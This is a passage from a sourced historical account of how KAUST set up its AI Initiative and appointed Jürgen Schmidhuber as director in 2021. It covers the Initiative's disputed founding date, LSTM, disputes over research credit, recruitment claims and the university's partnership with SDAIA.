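# The founding of KAUST's AI Initiative and the appointment of Jürgen Schmidhuber as its director in 2021

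## Setting up the AI Initiative, 2018 to 2021

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) is a graduate research university in Thuwal, on the Red Sea coast of Saudi Arabia. Its AI Initiative is a university-wide programme for research, teaching, entrepreneurship and outreach in artificial intelligence. The university started the programme under its third president, Tony Chan, and hired the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber to direct it from 1 October 2021. Most of the evidence for the Initiative's early years comes from the university's own announcements, job advertisements and event pages.

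### The university and its endowment

KAUST opened on 23 September 2009 with 71 faculty, and 374 students were due to start that autumn (Durrani, 2009, *Saudi Arabia opens huge new university*). It is still small, with 184 faculty and 1,851 students (KAUST, 2025). It awards only master's and doctoral degrees. Officials said at the time that they did not want to compete with existing Saudi universities for undergraduates. Two people familiar with the early planning gave Al-Shobakky (2018) another reason in *The University the King Built*: heavy demand from Saudi families for undergraduate places at a rich new university would have brought pressure to admit people through connections.

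Sources give KAUST's endowment as $10 billion or $20 billion, for different dates. Physics Today's *Saudi Arabia sets up research university* (2007) put it at roughly $10 billion before the campus existed, and Durrani repeated that figure at the opening. Al-Shobakky wrote in 2018 that the endowment had started at $10 billion and had reportedly grown to $20 billion, so the larger figure is less certain. According to KAUST, a trust in Guernsey holds part of the endowment, and the government funded that trust from oil revenue.

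The endowment lets KAUST offer professors unusually secure funding. According to Al-Shobakky, each receives a guaranteed "baseline" amount every year without writing grant applications, from $350,000 for a junior professor to more than $1 million for a senior one. New arrivals also get launch funds, which can include up to $3 million in equipment. KAUST does not offer tenure, because Saudi law gives foreigners few routes to permanent residence. Most full professors instead hold a five-year contract that the university renews every year until they turn sixty.

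Critics doubted from the start that money would be enough. Riazuddin, a Pakistani physicist who had taught for 15 years at another Saudi university, told Physics Today that "you cannot buy an environment and academic culture". The same doubt applies to any attempt to build an AI programme by recruiting from abroad.

### Chan's plan for a digital strand

Chan became president of KAUST in September 2018 and already knew the university well, having joined its board two years after it opened and served for six years. Chan has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, had run the mathematical and physical sciences directorate of the US National Science Foundation, and had just spent nearly a decade as president of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

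KAUST at that point described its research under four themes: energy, food, water and the environment. Computing was not among them. When KAUST opened, Durrani had listed its four research areas by discipline, and one was applied mathematics and computer science. The campus also had what KAUST called the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East. Under Chan, computing became a research theme in its own right, after mainly serving the other four.

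Chan set out the plan's four priorities in a 2019 interview with the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, which KAUST republished. The first was to align KAUST fully with Vision 2030, the Saudi government's plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. KAUST's 2008 articles of governance had already called it a catalyst for diversifying the Saudi economy, and Chan said of diversification, "This is what the university was created for." The second priority was to promote research, a goal Chan considered largely achieved, and to support innovation. The third was to grow from a base of about 150 professors and 1,000 students, and the fourth was to build partnerships with leading universities and large companies.

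KAUST was preparing to launch a "digital initiative" covering artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and robotics. Chan expected AI to be useful in health, energy and engineering, and described a separate smart healthcare initiative that would run alongside the digital one. KAUST had begun recruiting Saudi and foreign experts for both.

Recruitment was also the biggest challenge, Chan told the newspaper, because Facebook, Google, Amazon and even the regional ride-hailing firm Careem wanted the same young people as KAUST. The proposed answer was to specialise where the university had something the technology companies lacked, such as a close relationship with the state oil company Saudi Aramco, or the Red Sea and the desert sun as objects of study. That is a stronger pitch to researchers who want to apply machine learning to coral reefs or solar panels than to those in core machine learning,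 for whom the guaranteed funding probably counted for more.

The government was also planning around AI. In August 2019 a royal decree created the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which was to be the main state body for spreading the use of AI under Vision 2030, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to host Global AI Summit in 2020* (2019). Chan sat on an SDAIA committee for the national data and AI strategy, according to his official KAUST biography, *Prof. Tony Chan*. But the interview shows that KAUST was making its own plans around AI in 2019, and nothing in the record suggests that the university was acting on SDAIA's orders.

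The president could also build on research already under way at KAUST. Peter Richtárik, who joined in 2017, had worked with Google on federated learning, which lets an app learn from the private data on people's phones without anyone uploading it. By autumn 2019 he had about 50 machine-learning projects under way. One aimed to speed up the training of large models, which is slowed by the exchange of information between the many computers that share the work, by discarding part of that information. Marco Canini took an engineering approach to the same problem, developing a system that KAUST credited with a 300 percent increase in the number of training samples a model could process per second. Bernard Ghanem worked on teaching computers to understand video, and had won a Google research award in 2015 for ActivityNet, a large collection of videos for testing how well programs recognise human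 activities.

These researchers had also begun to meet through an informal forum called the Machine Learning Hub, which ran seminars, short courses and an online discussion space. It launched on 29 November 2018, less than three months after Chan took office, and Ghanem presented it to the campus in February 2019. KAUST kept a log of the Hub's news, which contains the earliest dated trace of the AI Initiative.

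### When the Initiative began

KAUST has given two incompatible accounts of when the Initiative was founded. In a September 2022 report on a government AI summit in Riyadh, KAUST wrote of "establishing the KAUST Artificial Intelligence Initiative in 2021" and naming Schmidhuber as its director. But KAUST's earlier pages show that the Initiative was operating well before 2021.

The Machine Learning Hub organised a training day with Amazon Web Services for 27 January 2020 "with support from the AI Initiative", according to the first 2020 entry in its log. A few days later Wolfgang Heidrich, a professor of computer science, gave a talk in the Hub's seminar series. His introduction in the notice for the talk, dated 5 February 2020 and still on KAUST's profile page *Wolfgang Heidrich*, includes the words "He leads the AI Initiative".

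It seems unlikely that someone added these phrases later, though universities do edit old web pages. The January entry is a call to sign up for an event that had not yet happened. The February notice lists Heidrich as director of KAUST's Visual Computing Center, a post that Heidrich left in 2021, so its wording must date from that year or earlier. And when KAUST announced Schmidhuber's appointment, it called Heidrich the "founding Interim Director", which makes sense only if the initiative already existed.

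In the 2019 interview, Chan still described the launch as upcoming, so the Initiative began between that interview and January 2020. It may have begun around the turn of the year, since the Hub's log credits a December 2019 meetup to the Hub alone and the January event to both the Hub and the Initiative, though a missing credit is weak evidence. The cybersecurity strand seems to have moved faster. KAUST's *Faculty Positions in CyberSecurity* (2019), an advertisement from June of that year, already refers to a "university-wide Cyber Security initiative".

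The simplest explanation for the 2021 date is that the 2022 report conflated the founding with the arrival of the permanent director, since it mentions both in one sentence. Alternatively, the Initiative may have received a budget or a formal status in 2021 that it had lacked before. *Leading the Future of AI Research*, an article in KAUST's own magazine that autumn, has a subtitle about the Initiative attracting talent "as it scales up", which could fit either explanation. No known document settles the question.

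No launch notice or annual report is known for the AI Initiative. Its sister programme in health did have a public launch. KAUST's *Virtual launch of Smart-Health Initiative* shows Chan and the Saudi minister of health signing a memorandum of understanding. But that ceremony may have taken place after the programme had started, because KAUST (2020) already described the health initiative as launched on a conference page dated January 2020, and an online ceremony most likely took place during the pandemic. KAUST seems to have usually started such programmes before announcing them. The first big announcement about the AI Initiative was the name of its director.

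### What the Initiative was for

KAUST gives its fullest statement of the Initiative's purpose on a short web page. It says it wants to become "an international leader in Artificial Intelligence research, education, and entrepreneurship" and calls the Initiative a first step towards that. The September 2021 announcement adds two aims tied to national policy. None of these texts gives a number or a deadline, so some of the aims are much harder to check than others.

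**Research leadership** is the vaguest of them, because KAUST did not say how it would measure leadership. *Leading the Future of AI Research* reports that in July 2021 KAUST researchers placed Saudi Arabia among the top 20 countries by number of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's most selective meetings, and that every Saudi paper there came from KAUST. This was the one indicator KAUST offered, but it ranks countries rather than universities and counts papers regardless of their influence. It also predates Schmidhuber's arrival, so it is more useful as a baseline for later progress than as evidence of what he achieved as director.

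Progress in education and entrepreneurship can in principle be checked by counting courses, degree programmes, graduates and start-up companies. It is harder to tell how much the Initiative contributed, because KAUST already taught machine learning and supported start-ups before the Initiative existed.

**Embedding AI in the university's other work** meant bringing together faculty from across KAUST on joint projects, partly to grow what the university called its "external visibility". Such projects would be traceable through papers with authors from several departments. Appointing a famous director would go some way towards meeting the publicity goal, regardless of the research results.

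The first of the two national aims concerned data from the gigaprojects, very large state building schemes such as NEOM, a planned city in north-west Saudi Arabia. KAUST expected AI to help analyse the "huge amounts of data" coming from them and to help design how that data is gathered. The announcement names no dataset, contract or published result that could be used to check this. The one modest precedent was a student contest in 2020, described in KAUST's *NEOM Artificial Intelligence Challenge*. Heidrich and a colleague, Jeff Shamma, invited teams of three to five students to write a one-page proposal for using AI in energy, entertainment or mobility, and three teams would go on to represent the university. The contest shows that KAUST had a working contact with NEOM, but not that it was analysing the project's data.

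KAUST also expected AI to play "a big role" in the energy transition, through work on hydrogen, carbon capture, solar and wind power. Any result in this area would be hard to credit to the Initiative, because energy had been a core theme since the university's early years and Chan had also started a separate initiative on circular carbon. A KAUST paper that used machine learning to improve a solar cell, for example, could have come from the AI Initiative, the existing energy research or the circular carbon initiative.

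The magazine article also lists fields for the Initiative to pursue: machine learning, deep learning, robotics, bioinformatics, natural language processing and unconventional computer architectures for all of these. The list excludes almost nothing in AI. The choice of subjects was left to the new director. *Professor Jürgen Schmidhuber appointed as the Director*, the notice from KAUST's computing division, includes planning "the research focus of the AI Initiative" among Schmidhuber's duties. By then the Initiative had existed for at least twenty months.

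### Who ran it before October 2021

Heidrich, the interim director, came from computer graphics. After a doctorate at Erlangen in 1999 and a career at the University of British Columbia, Heidrich moved to KAUST in 2014 to direct the Visual Computing Center. Research there concerned cameras whose lenses and image-processing software are designed together, increasingly with machine learning, so Heidrich used AI heavily but was not primarily an AI researcher. *Wolfgang Heidrich*, Heidrich's own short biography, lists the directorship of the Center from 2014 to 2021 but not the AI Initiative. The omission is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the interim directorship was a caretaker role held alongside a larger job.

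The deputy director, Ghanem, also belonged to the Visual Computing Center. Ghanem had studied at the American University of Beirut and the University of Illinois, worked at an Illinois research centre in Singapore, and come to KAUST in 2012. It is unclear when Ghanem became deputy director. An undated KAUST profile lists the title next to a 2020 prize, and the September 2021 announcement also uses it. Years later, according to KAUST's *Leadership*, the Initiative's operations manager also managed the Center. In its first phase, the AI Initiative looks more like an extra task for an existing institute than a new institute.

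While Heidrich and Ghanem ran the programme, KAUST was hiring for it, or at least for the same purpose. In *Assistant/Associate/Full Professor in Machine Learning and Applications of AI 2020* (2020), an advertisement that closed in July 2020, KAUST sought computer scientists at every rank as part of a "strategic expansion" in the field and promised more posts in later years.

Lawrence Carin's appointment as provost was the most senior AI appointment before Schmidhuber's. Chan announced it on 7 January 2021 in a letter to staff, published by KAUST (2021). The search had begun in October 2019, and Heidrich sat on the search committee. Carin was vice president for research at Duke University in North Carolina, had co-written more than 450 papers and had helped found two machine learning companies. Chan wrote that this background was "very relevant to the new digital thematic priority at KAUST"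 and would help attract talent. Duke Today's *Research VP Carin to Depart for Provost Role at KAUST* (2021) confirms his career details and reports that KAUST officials hoped he would help attract talent. Chan expected Carin in early February, but according to the Duke article he would leave Duke at the end of that month.

Carin, a machine-learning researcher who became provost in early 2021, did not run the AI Initiative, but his post gave him more power over its future than Heidrich had. Chan had newly defined the provost's job to include recruiting, promoting and retaining faculty as well as overseeing the curriculum and new academic programmes, and the deans now reported to the provost. Any director who wanted to hire professors or start a degree in AI would need the provost's support.

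## Choosing and appointing a director

KAUST chose Jürgen Schmidhuber to take over from Heidrich. He was one of the best-known researchers in neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. In the autumn of 2021 he was 58 and had worked since 1995 at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. He was known above all for Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a neural network for sequences such as speech and text, which he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997.

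### How LSTM works

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and combines each new item with numbers kept from the previous step. Early recurrent networks had trouble learning from items far back in the sequence. Training works backwards from a mistake to calculate how much each earlier step contributed to it, multiplying the correction by some factor at every step. If that factor is 0.9, only about 0.003 percent of the correction is left after 100 steps. Hochreiter had analysed this "vanishing gradient" problem in a 1991 thesis that Schmidhuber supervised.

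LSTM adds a memory cell, a stored number that the network carries forward from step to step. In the standard version, the network updates the cell like this:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

Here c(t) is the content of the cell at step t, and g(t) is new information the network could add to it. The forget gate f(t) and the input gate i(t) are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the current item and its previous output. When the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate is close to 0, the old content passes through almost unchanged, and so does the correction during training. A third gate controls how much of the content affects the output. In the sentence "The keys that I left in the car are missing", for example, a cell could store the fact that "keys" is plural until the network reaches the verb. The 1997 design had no forget gate, which Schmidhuber, Felix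 Gers and Fred Cummins added in 2000.

Technology companies used LSTM widely in the 2010s. Google announced in 2015 that LSTM had helped cut voicemail transcription errors by 49 percent, according to *AI pioneer Schmidhuber bets on Saudi Arabia for trillion-dollar breakthrough*, an Al-Monitor interview from a little over two years after his move to KAUST. By the time of the interview, the 1997 LSTM paper had more than 100,000 citations. KAUST (2021) wrote that networks from Schmidhuber's lab were on three billion devices by the mid-2010s, and listed Android speech recognition, Google Translate, Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa among their uses.

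Some of the university's figures need caution. KAUST's September 2021 announcements gave a single figure for Google Translate and Facebook of more than four billion translations a day. *Leading the Future of AI Research*, the magazine article from that autumn, gives about 30 billion a day for Facebook alone. The larger figure is not a simple misprint, because the magazine also correctly converts it to nearly 350,000 messages per second. KAUST gave no source for either number. Both would mean very wide use, so the discrepancy matters more for the reliability of KAUST's publicity than for Schmidhuber's standing.

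When KAUST hired Schmidhuber in 2021, his most influential invention, LSTM, was 24 years old and no longer the leading method for language. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, had replaced it in most new language systems. A transformer compares the words in a passage directly with each other instead of passing a memory from one word to the next.

### Image recognition and self-improving AI

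Schmidhuber's group had also produced important results in computer vision. According to KAUST, in 2011 it became the first to win official contests in the field with deep neural networks that outperformed people. Here, "outperformed" means only that the networks made fewer errors than people on the contest images. In 2012 the group won a medical imaging contest on detecting cancer. It had greatly sped up its networks by running them on graphics processors, chips originally designed for video games. These results suited KAUST well because its existing AI work was strongest in visual computing and Chan was planning a health programme alongside the digital one.

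Schmidhuber had a much more ambitious goal throughout his career. He told Arab News in 2023 that as a teenager in the 1970s he had wanted to build a machine that would become much smarter than him through "recursive self-improvement". Such a machine would improve its own abilities, including its ability to improve itself. His 1987 diploma thesis was about learning how to learn, and he later designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change would be useful.

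Schmidhuber told Al-Monitor that running the AI Initiative was compatible with his old goal of building an AI smarter than himself "such that I can retire". He has kept pursuing it elsewhere too. In September 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to a Tokyo company, where he will be involved in a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, according to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026). The goal may have made the KAUST job more attractive to him, but KAUST did not name it as an aim of the Initiative in any of its announcements.

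### Disputes over credit

Schmidhuber was also known for arguing with other researchers about who had invented what. Al-Monitor calls him "a somewhat contentious figure" who has received less recognition than his peers in Silicon Valley. It also cites a 2018 Bloomberg headline that called him the "godfather the AI community wants to forget" and a November 2023 post by Elon Musk that read "Schmidhuber invented everything."

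Schmidhuber complains that the field has forgotten much of its history. In 2015 he argued that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, cited each other heavily and failed to credit earlier pioneers. LeCun told the New York Times that Schmidhuber kept claiming credit he did not deserve. Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had given no examples, and published long accounts of the disputes with references to the original papers. He seeks credit for others too. He has called the Soviet scientist Alexey Ivakhnenko the father of deep learning, and Sakana AI praised him for championing the Japanese researchers Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-Ichi Amari.

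One of these disputes concerns generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces outputs such as images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers usually credit the method to a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Schmidhuber had described two competing networks in 1990. One produced outputs, the other tried to predict their consequences, and the first did well when the second predicted badly. He regards the 2014 method as a special case of this. The dispute is partly about whether credit for an invention should depend more on the first statement of a general idea, which would favor Schmidhuber, or on the specific version that other researchers took up.

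During September 2021, KAUST moved towards Schmidhuber's side in the disputes over credit. The notice of 2 September did not mention adversarial networks, but the full version of a longer article, published by 21 September, credited his group with establishing "artificial curiosity through generative adversarial neural networks" as well as linear transformers, a simplified form of the transformer. KAUST did not mention that other researchers contested such claims. There is no evidence that the disputes helped or hindered the appointment.

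### The announcement

KAUST's computing division, rather than the president's office, issued the earliest known announcement on 2 September 2021, stating that Schmidhuber would join on 1 October. Press coverage followed within days. Arab News' *Who's Who* (2021), a profile last updated on 7 September, repeats most of KAUST's claims about his career in similar words, so it does little to confirm them. In its own article on 21 September, the university wrote that KAUST had "recently announced" the appointment. KAUST's list of news about Schmidhuber gives the same dates for the announcement and the article.

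The September texts all describe Schmidhuber's start as a future event, but there is good evidence that he was in the post that autumn. KAUST invited its staff and students to a lecture on 31 October about his work and his vision for the Initiative. In November he was recruiting as its director in *Hiring Faculty, PostDocs, and PhD Students in AI at KAUST*.

### The job

Schmidhuber's four main tasks at KAUST were to recruit professors, develop educational programmes, develop entrepreneurial activities, and work with public and private organisations. Under the notice of 2 September, he was also to "lead and work with" professors already at KAUST who were interested in AI. On 21 September KAUST added "top student prospects" to the people he would recruit and described these tasks as his initial focus. According to the magazine article, KAUST was expected to work with the National Center for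 AI, a division of SDAIA, on academic programmes, support for young companies, and infrastructure and data for research.

None of these texts states how many professors or students Schmidhuber was supposed to recruit, or by when. They also don't make clear how much authority he had over existing staff, since "lead and work with" could mean anything from managing a department to chairing an informal network.

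The directorship came with a professorship in computer science. KAUST lists both titles on its website, although the September announcements mention only the directorship. The professorship gave Schmidhuber a place in an academic department, where he could supervise students and run his own research group. He would therefore have to divide his time between his own research, the wider programme and the posts he kept in Switzerland.

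### The reasons each side gave

Chan called Schmidhuber "a seminal leader in AI and machine learning" and said that the appointment showed the commitment KAUST and Saudi Arabia were making to the field, KAUST reported. The magazine wrote that Schmidhuber's international reputation would add "gravitas" and speed up the Initiative's development. Neither text explains why KAUST chose him over other prominent researchers.

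Schmidhuber gave his most specific explanations for joining KAUST in later interviews. He told Al-Monitor that KAUST had "offered excellent conditions and made it easy to switch". He did not specify the conditions, but his November 2021 hiring call offered recruits competitive salaries, free housing and no taxes. In 2023 he told Arab News that KAUST's leaders understood how much AI would change, strongly supported research on it "and convinced me to come here". These accounts are plausible, but he gave them while working for KAUST. He gave at least one at a university event, where he was unlikely to dwell on any doubts.

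He also liked to point out that KAUST had the highest "impact per faculty" of any university, ahead of Caltech. Al-Monitor links this to a 2016 ranking, while Arab News quotes him in 2023 as saying it was true "now". Such measures usually divide citations by the number of professors, which favours a graduate university like KAUST, where a few well-funded professors employ many other researchers. The result is some evidence that KAUST's research groups are productive, but it covers all subjects, so it is weak evidence of strength in AI.

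His most ambitious reason was his hope, expressed in the magazine, that the Initiative would "help create a new golden age for science", particularly in "automatic information processing". He compared this to the Islamic golden age, which began more than a thousand years ago, when the Middle East led the world in science and technology. KAUST quotes a version on its website that omits the reference to information processing, and Schmidhuber repeated the comparison at the launch of a summer school in 2023. The idea of a new golden age fitted the Saudi government's ambitions well, but as a goal for the Initiative it is even harder to check than "international leader".

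### The precedent of Jean-Lou Chameau

KAUST had recruited a famous outsider before. In February 2013 it hired Jean-Lou Chameau, then president of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), as its second president. Chameau, like Schmidhuber later, cited the university's resources and mission as reasons for the move. He considered the job historically significant and thought KAUST could "have a dramatic impact" on Saudi Arabia and the wider world, according to AP's *Caltech president to lead Saudi Arabian university* (2013).

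Times Higher Education's *Jean-Lou Chameau* credits Chameau with developing one of the fastest-rising institutions in higher education, citing KAUST's 19th place in a Nature Index list of institutions whose output of high-quality research papers had grown most. But a new university with a large endowment would probably have grown quickly under many presidents, so the ranking cannot show how much of the growth was due to him.

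The two jobs were also very different. Chameau had been provost of Georgia Tech and had then run Caltech, a small research university of the kind KAUST wanted to become. At KAUST he had authority over the whole institution. Schmidhuber was famous for his research, and he was taking over one programme within the university. Under KAUST's published general hiring rules, a dean draws up each division's annual hiring plan, the provost and the vice president for research endorse it, and the president approves it. A director could therefore find candidates and argue for them, but could not appoint them alone.

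A well-known director can still bring a young programme attention and students. Schmidhuber drew press attention within a week of the first notice, and students who want to work on neural networks have an obvious reason to apply to someone who helped invent them. He had supervised strong students before, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Keeping people is harder, and Schmidhuber told Al-Monitor that foreign laboratories were already trying to hire the university's AI researchers. A programme that depends on one person's name is also vulnerable if that person leaves. Chameau retired as KAUST's president in August 2017 after four years, a decision the university's chairman announced "with deep regret", and his successor, Chan, did not take office until September 2018.

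### What KAUST has not published

KAUST does not appear to have published a job advertisement for the directorship, an account of the search, or Schmidhuber's salary, budget or length of term. It was more open about some other appointments. KAUST (2013) reported that the board committee voted unanimously for Chameau on 16 February. In a letter about Carin, the provost, Chan said when that search had begun and who sat on the committee. KAUST also advertised its AI professorships in 2020, without mentioning the directorship.

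An exception in KAUST's general hiring rules could have allowed the appointment to happen without a public search. Normally, the university must advertise an academic post for at least a month, and a candidate for full professor needs six reference letters and gives two talks. A committee then advises the president. But under a "fast track" for senior scholars of "unusual scholarly achievements and preeminence", the provost can waive the regular search and committee requirements after a detailed letter from the dean. Schmidhuber fits this description, but the rules are undated and there is no evidence that KAUST used the fast track for him.

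The usual terms for professors also leave the length of his contract uncertain. Al-Shobakky described rolling five-year contracts whose renewals stop when a professor turns sixty. Schmidhuber turned sixty in January 2023, so on those terms he would have had one renewal and a contract running until about October 2027, but KAUST may well have agreed different terms with him. The Initiative's budget is even more uncertain, because the guaranteed annual funding is for professors' own research groups, and KAUST has not said what additional money, if any, came with the directorship.

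## Hiring faculty and students and building programmes

Schmidhuber began recruiting publicly on 23 November 2021, less than two months after he started, with a call on a machine-learning mailing list for professors, postdocs and doctoral students. KAUST had let him choose the AI Initiative's research focus, so the call is the best evidence of what he wanted it to study.

### The hiring call of November 2021

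Schmidhuber was looking for three groups of researchers. The first would do fundamental work on neural networks, language, computer vision, robotics, the theory of AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He wanted to advance the field "on all fronts".

Researchers in the second group would apply AI to other sciences, such as medicine, drug design, chemistry, climate science and solar cells. Schmidhuber asked for people whose main expertise was in the other science and who had already collected and managed data for machine learning, for example by automating laboratory experiments. They would work in one of twelve existing KAUST centres. This was a sensible plan for a small university, because a chemist who joined the Catalysis Center would already have laboratories and colleagues there. It also fitted Chan's 2019 idea of specialising where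 technology companies had less to offer.

The third group would combine reinforcement learning with soft robotics, the building of robots from flexible materials. A robot that learns by trial and error fails often, and a rigid one that keeps falling over will eventually break. Schmidhuber wanted machines with many sensors that could learn "like babies", through experiments they invented themselves, without getting damaged.

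He also invited outstanding researchers outside these groups, and said that KAUST was hiring faculty at every level. For his own research group he wanted postdocs and doctoral students to work on LSTM and related networks, transformers, programs that learn how to learn, and robots that can observe only part of their surroundings. They could also collaborate with his separate team in Switzerland. He offered competitive salaries, free housing and no taxes, but gave no salary figures, number of posts or deadline.

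Schmidhuber did not list AI safety or alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, though specialists in these areas could still have applied under his open invitation. Safety was evidently not a priority, since he did list "the formal theory of fun & creativity".

### The claim about impact per faculty

Schmidhuber opened the call by describing KAUST as the university with "the world's highest impact per faculty". The claim goes back to the 2016/17 edition of the world rankings by the British company QS, published five years earlier. In *Celebrating Global Recognition*, Chameau (2016) told the campus that KAUST had come first in citations per faculty, one of the ranking's indicators. KAUST (2014) reported that the university was 12th worldwide for research impact in the QS ranking two years before that.

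QS's *Citations per Faculty* explains that the company divides six years of citations to papers from a five-year period by the number of faculty. QS also evens out the influence of five broad subject areas, because researchers in some subjects publish and cite far more than in others. This probably helped KAUST, which is strong in engineering and has no medical school. QS revised the indicator in 2015, the year before KAUST came first, so part of KAUST's rise from 12th may reflect the new method.

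KAUST's own totals show why a small research university does well on such a measure. KAUST's *Academic Information Observatory* (2025) counted 854,931 citations and 183 faculty in March 2025, or about 4,670 citations per professor. (The QS figure differs because it counts only recent papers.) But KAUST also employed 974 research scientists and postdocs, more than five for every professor, who help write the papers. Dividing the citations among all 1,157 people gives about 740 each. KAUST also has no undergraduates, so it doesn't need the extra professors that other universities employ to teach them.

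The number of citations per professor can rise when professors leave. KAUST's *Academic Review and Planning Unit* (2024) lists 828,407 citations and 194 faculty for March 2024. Over the following year citations grew by 3.2 percent, but citations per professor grew by 9.4 percent, and about two thirds of that growth came from the drop in faculty numbers. Schmidhuber used this ratio to recruit professors, but hiring many of them would lower it at first, because new professors count in full before their KAUST papers have had time to attract citations.

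Schmidhuber continued to make the claim in the present tense, using it in *Rising Stars in AI Symposium 19-21 Feb 2023 at KAUST* (Schmidhuber, 2022) to advertise a meeting for young researchers. By March 2024, KAUST's summary of its achievements instead featured fifth place in the Nature Index list of young universities, and a year later it featured first place among Arab universities in the Times Higher Education ranking. One might expect KAUST to mention a current world first, but its absence from a short summary is weak evidence that KAUST had lost it.

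### Did the university grow?

Chan's 2019 faculty and student figures are a baseline for measuring the growth of the whole university. In the interview that KAUST republished, he said, "We can increase these numbers by 50%," but he set no date.

| | Faculty | Students | Research scientists and postdocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan's figures, 2019 | about 150 | about 1,000 | 400 to 500 (postdocs only) |
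| With 50 percent growth | 225 | 1,500 | no target |
| March 2024 | 194 | 1,620 | 952 |
| March 2025 | 183 | 1,741 | 974 |

KAUST passed the student target by March 2024 and had 1,741 students a year later, about 74 percent above Chan's baseline. It had 185 faculty in November 2025, up 23 percent on 2019 but still 40 short of the target. The number of students per professor rose from about seven in 2019 to between nine and ten in March 2025. That is still low by most universities' standards, but nearly all of these students are doing research degrees or advanced courses that need a professor's attention.

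These totals cover every subject, and KAUST does not appear to have published a count of the AI professors it hired from 2022 on. Lists of people connected with the Initiative can't provide that count, because professors could belong to it while holding a post elsewhere in the university. For example, Di Wang finished a doctorate in 2020 and runs a laboratory on privacy and trustworthy AI. KAUST described Wang as an assistant professor of computer science and "a core member of the AI Initiative", which does not show whether the Initiative played any part in the appointment. Total faculty fell between 2024 and 2025, so departures across the university outnumbered any new AI professors that year.

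### Papers at NeurIPS

Schmidhuber used a more specific measure of KAUST's strength in AI, the number of its papers at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference. In the hiring call, he announced 17 full papers for 2021. He later gave a total of 24 for 2022 on his home page, apparently the last total that he or KAUST announced.

Schmidhuber can take little credit for the 17 papers, because NeurIPS normally tells researchers in September which papers it has accepted, and he joined KAUST in October. Some of the 24 papers may have come from his group or from people he recruited, but KAUST has not said how many. Professors who were there before him, such as Peter Richtárik, were already productive.

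KAUST's count also depends on the size of the conference. NeurIPS accepted 2,672 main papers in 2022 (Castella i Sapé, 2022, *10 Topics and 50 Papers You Shouldn't Miss*), so KAUST had about 0.9 percent of them. The conference accepted 3,218 in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023) and 5,290 in 2025 (Xiamen University, 2025, *NeurIPS 2025 showcases cutting-edge AI research*). KAUST would have needed about 29 papers in 2023 and 48 in 2025 to keep its share.

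The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, which specialises in the field, had slightly more NeurIPS papers than KAUST in 2022, according to MBZUAI's *27 papers accepted at NeurIPS* (2022). One professor, Kun Zhang, was an author of ten of them, so a single appointment can change such a count a great deal. The next year MBZUAI had 53 papers, nearly twice as many, while the conference's main track grew by only a fifth (MBZUAI, 2023). Even if KAUST's count had also doubled, the cause could have been a wider Gulf boom in AI research as much as its director's work. A better test would compare papers by professors hired after October 2021 with those by professors already at KAUST.

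KAUST's later publicity suggests that faculty who were there before Schmidhuber produced some of its best-known results. KAUST (2025) singled out two of them, Richtárik and Marco Canini, when it described its research on training large models. Richtárik's team had found the fastest possible training methods for processors that work at different speeds, which KAUST called the solution to a 75-year-old problem. One of his doctoral students, Kaja Gruntkowska, had received the first Google PhD fellowship in the Gulf states.

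### "AI + X" and the agreement with SDAIA

Schmidhuber's clearest contribution to a new programme at KAUST was a funding scheme for "AI + X", where X is another science. Chan announced in September 2022 that he and Schmidhuber had "just recently introduced" it, according to Saudi Gazette's *A conversation with KAUST president on AI + X* (2022). Chan said that KAUST's professors were pursuing at least 30 directions in the area. He gave no budget and did not say that the scheme funded all of them, and some of the work he mentioned had started before the scheme.

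Chan wanted AI researchers and other scientists to exchange ideas. The other scientists would get better tools, and the AI researchers would get large, unusual data sets with which to improve their methods. In one project, KAUST and the King Faisal Specialist Hospital planned to combine genetic data with medical and family histories to diagnose diseases caused by a single gene. Other researchers were studying how glia, cells that support the brain's neurons, coordinate their work using little energy, in the hope of designing more efficient neural networks.

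Schmidhuber gave Al-Monitor another example, the "artificial chemist", a neural network that learns from many past reactions to predict what a mixture of substances will produce at a given temperature and pressure with a given catalyst. Researchers could use the predictions to choose which new materials to make, such as membranes that remove salt from seawater more efficiently. The idea has outlasted most of the Initiative's plans, and in November 2025 KAUST was still planning an automated chemistry laboratory, by then called the AIChemist.

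The government was a partner in much of the teaching. Ajel's *SDAIA, KAUST Co-Sign MoU in AI Research and Innovation* reports that KAUST and SDAIA, the state body for data and AI, agreed to launch a joint research centre. The report is undated, but the rest of the agreement closely matches the plans that KAUST's magazine described in autumn 2021, so Chan and SDAIA's National Center for AI had probably signed it by then.

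By the time Chan announced the joint centre in September 2022, the emphasis had moved towards teaching. He said in Saudi Gazette's *KAUST, SDAIA announce Center of Excellence in Data Science and AI* (2022) that the centre would "focus on educational development and upskilling the new generation of Saudi citizens in AI". KAUST says the centre also aims to fund applied research at the university on problems that SDAIA and its partners face in health, water, food and energy.

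KAUST Academy, a training programme previously called the Lifelong Learning Initiative, did much of the teaching. It ran practical AI workshops with SDAIA, and in 2023 it held one summer school for high-school pupils and another for top undergraduates, Arab News reported. KAUST takes only graduate students, so the Academy reached Saudis whom the university could not admit to a degree. This probably did more for the national goal of training Saudis than for the Initiative's research, although some of the undergraduates may have later applied to KAUST.

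### Students who leave and chips that arrive late

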